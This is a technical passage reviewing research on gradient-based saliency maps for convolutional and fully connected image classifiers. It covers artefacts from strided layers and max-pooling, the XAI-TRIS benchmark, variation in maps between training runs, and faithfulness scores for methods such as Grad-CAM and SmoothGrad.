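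The filter can also be smaller than its stride, as in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which contain one-pixel filters with a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer passes a gradient back to only a quarter of its input positions, always on the same grid. In ResNet-34, parallel layers can still carry a gradient to the remaining positions, so the gradient is uneven across the grid rather than zero at those positions. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) traces the pattern to the backward pass of a strided layer. That backward pass is a transposed convolution, which also leaves checkerboards when networks use it to enlarge images.

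Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window. If a window contains 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, the whole gradient goes to the 5. Average pooling would give each of the four values a quarter. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contained at each layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump at every max-pooling step between its blocks. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same jumps, so training had not caused them. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the fine detail considerably.

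Muzellec and colleagues call these patterns artefacts and remove them by filtering out the gradient's high frequencies. However, the patterns are correct as a measure of sensitivity. A tiny change to the 4.9 leaves the output of max-pooling unchanged, although a rise of 0.2 would make it the largest value in the block. In a test, the filtered gradient predicted the output for slightly altered images nearly as well as the original gradient did. The removed detail therefore mattered little for the changes they tried, though smooth changes would hardly have revealed its effect.

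They chose the cut-off frequency for each network and method to maximise a score based on adding and removing pixels. Filtering then improved that score for every gradient method they tested. Some of this gain was expected, since they had tuned the filter on the same score, but it still suggests that fine detail makes it harder to predict the effect of larger changes.

### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

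To compare the two kinds of network, one needs to train both on the same images. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, did this with images whose relevant pixels they knew, the benchmark on which Gjølbye and colleagues later tested PatternLocal. Each dataset had 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, 90% of them for training. The images contained tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. There were four tasks:

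- Fixed shapes, added: one class has a T near the top left, the other an L near the bottom right. The shape's brightness adds to the background.
- Fixed shapes, multiplied: the positions are the same, but the shape scales the background down instead of adding to it.
- Moving shapes: the T or L appears at a random place, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other they differ.

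The background was white noise, smoothed noise or a greyscale photograph. Smoothing makes nearby pixels vary together, so pixels beside the shape can act as suppressor variables.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a four-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network with four convolutional layers. Max-pooling followed each convolutional layer, but the windows moved one pixel at a time, so the network lacked the grids that larger strides produce. They applied sixteen attribution methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME, several versions of SHAP and, for the convolutional network only, Guided Grad-CAM. For comparison, they also scored two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

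The first score measured how far a map's weight would have to move to match the relevant pixels, the second measured what share of the weight lay on those pixels, and the third counted how many of the top-ranked pixels were relevant. Clark and colleagues plotted the results but did not tabulate them, so the last column below gives their comparison in words. The other columns give test accuracy, first for the fully connected network and then for the convolutional network.

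| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs | Maps that scored better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes, added | 87.9% / 90.1% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 86.2% / 93.9% | Similar in most cases |
| Fixed shapes, multiplied | 85.8% / 100.0% | 89.2% / 98.5% | 91.2% / 91.3% | Fully connected, relatively |
| Moving shapes | 88.9% / 100.0% | 99.5% / 100.0% | 92.0% / 99.9% | Convolutional |
| XOR | 99.9% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.9% / 100.0% | Fully connected, relatively |

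The linear model could solve only the first task, with accuracies of 89.7%, 100.0% and 87.5% on the three backgrounds.

Differences in accuracy don't explain the overall pattern in map quality. With multiplied shapes on white noise, the fully connected network was 14 points less accurate, yet its maps did relatively well. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but the convolutional network's maps still put more of their weight on the relevant pixels with a few of the methods. For moving shapes on white noise, however, the convolutional network had both better maps and higher accuracy, so its maps may have been better because it had learned the task better. Scoring only images that all the models classified correctly reduces this problem but does not remove it.

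In a smaller version of the benchmark, with images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fully connected network reached 99.9% accuracy on moving shapes in smoothed noise, and the convolutional network reached 88.8%. Most methods still gave better maps for the convolutional network when the shapes moved. On the other tasks, the linear model tended to have the best maps, followed by the fully connected network and then the convolutional one.

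The ten-coordinate example from earlier suggests why it matters that the signal moves. The leaky network *f* added up all the positions before its units, while *g* had a separate pair of units for each position, so its gradient marked only the position with the signal. A convolutional network can do something like *g* with only four numbers, however many positions there are. It needs two filters of width one, with weights 3 and −3 and a bias of −1 each. Where there is no signal, both filters are inactive and the gradient is zero. A fully connected network has to learn each position separately, and standard training tends to favour the shared units of *f*. Convolution doesn't guarantee a cleaner map, though. The gradients of the convolutional ResNet18 that Shah and colleagues trained also marked the null block in BlockMNIST.

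If the shapes never move, nothing can leak from other positions, and a fully connected network can learn large weights at the right pixels. Clark and colleagues likewise think their results reflect how well each design suits fixed or moving patterns. They tested only one network of each kind, so the result may not hold for other sizes.

The Laplace filter, an edge detector, beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving-shape and XOR tasks when the backgrounds were smoothed. The shapes have fairly sharp edges and the smoothed background has none, so the filter finds the shape without any information about the network. Clark and colleagues warn that they had to make the moving shapes stand out strongly for the networks to reach 80% accuracy.

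They define the right answer by how they made the images, not by what each network computes. They accept that a network may use only some of the relevant pixels, so they chose scores that are lenient about omissions but strict about marks elsewhere. If a network uses the smoothed background as a suppressor, to cancel noise on the shape, a map that correctly shows this gets a lower score. A low score can therefore mean that the map is wrong, that the network uses suppressors, or that it has learned the task indirectly.

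The benchmark also avoids the main cause of dots in the corners of digit maps, which is untrained weights. Its noisy backgrounds vary at every pixel, so the fully connected network's weights for every pixel get at least some training. The network would probably have done worse on a benchmark with black margins.

### Maps that change between training runs

Convolutional networks may share weights across positions, but they still start from random ones. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, the set of larger photographs used in the work on speckle. The copies differed only in their random choices, and all had a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, Woerl and colleagues divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it:

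signal-to-noise ratio = |mean map| / |standard deviation|

A ratio of 1 means that the part shared by all the networks is as large as the amount by which a typical network differs from it. The table gives the average ratios on Imagenette.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad (on integrated gradients) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
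| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

For the plain gradient, the variation was larger than the common part in every network. The ratio of the common part to the variation was still above the 0.18 or so expected from thirty unrelated noise maps, so the gradients had something in common, but two networks of equal accuracy could mark quite different places. For one photograph of a golf ball, a network's map had almost no overlap with the average, although Woerl and colleagues chose this example because it was extreme.

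The starting weights were only part of the cause. The ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83 when all the networks started from the same weights and differed only in the randomness of training, such as the order of the images. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothes, wider layers raised the ratio and extra layers lowered it. Adding ReLU or max-pooling lowered the ratio a lot.

Grad-CAM was the steadiest method, but the ratio overstates how steady it is. Its final ReLU makes every score zero or positive, so even unrelated maps have a common part. Signed noise would give a ratio of about 0.7 after a ReLU, compared with 0.18 without one. The last-layer ratios on Imagenette are well above 0.7, but VGG19's ratio of 0.82 on the small CIFAR-10 photographs is not much better than chance.

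None of this shows that the maps are unfaithful. Networks trained from different starts may rely on different details, in which case accurate maps would differ too. Woerl and colleagues make this point about SHAP, which had the lowest ratios. They focus mainly on users who want to learn about the data, such as doctors looking for signs of a disease in tissue samples. These users can average the maps of 30 networks, which raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5. The average doesn't help someone auditing a single network, because it doesn't describe any particular one of the 30.

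Woerl and colleagues did not train fully connected networks, where even more starting weights survive training. But their results still cast doubt on comparisons between one map from each kind of network, since a second training run might have given a different impression.

### Recent measurements

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares many attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 565 photographs with known object outlines. The table shows four of them. The first score is the share of the map's weight on the object. The second and third are the class logit as the most important parts of the image are replaced with the image's average value, pixel by pixel for the second and in patches of 39 by 39 pixels for the third. Lower is better for both. The last score is the map's rank correlation with the map of a network whose convolutional and fully connected layers have random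 weights.

| Network | Method | Share on object | Pixels removed | Patches removed | Correlation after randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 0.522 | 10.96 | 6.47 | 0.013 |
| VGG-16 | SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 9.24 | 5.77 | 0.084 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 | 6.44 | 0.207 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.557 | 12.47 | 5.64 | −0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.481 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 0.148 |
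| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 5.17 | 4.43 | 0.233 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 5.83 | 4.95 | 0.277 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.664 | 6.15 | 4.34 | 0.020 |

Grad-CAM put more weight on the object than the plain gradient did, especially in ResNet-50. This may be because ResNet-50 averages each grid before its last layer, and Grad-CAM divides up the logit exactly in networks that do this. But the two networks also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

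When single pixels were removed, the logit fell faster with the plain gradient's ranking than with Grad-CAM's, but Grad-CAM did better when patches were removed. Grad-CAM's map has at most 14 by 14 cells, so it can rank patches but can't rank pixels finely. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the pixel test covers only the first fifth of the removals and the patch test covers all of them. Still, the choice of test can reverse the order of two methods on the same network, so anyone claiming that one map is more faithful has to specify the kind of change the map predicts.

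SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on the first three scores in both networks, which supports using it to predict the effect of larger changes.

### Model, method or task

The attribution method probably accounts for much of the apparent advantage of convolutional networks. On the same ResNet-50 and photographs, switching from the gradient to Grad-CAM raised the share of weight on the object from 0.48 to 0.66. Fully connected networks have no equivalent of Grad-CAM, so comparing their gradient maps with a ResNet's Grad-CAM maps changes both the method and the network.

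For the same attribution method, which network has the better maps depends on the task. XAI-TRIS found opposite results for moving and fixed shapes. In the DiffROAR test, the gradients of standard ResNets ranked the pixels of photographs worse than chance. MNIST falls between the moving and fixed cases, because its digits are roughly centred but their strokes vary in position.

Some differences between the maps do come from the model itself. With shared filters, the first layer has no separate weights for each pixel that could stay untrained, and the network can more easily respond only where the evidence is. Shared filters also add grid patterns to the maps and tend to make them trace edges. The sensible way to choose between the two kinds of network by their maps is to train several of each on the actual task and explain them all with the same method. Covering patches of one fixed size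 would work for both, since it doesn't require a spatial layout inside the network.
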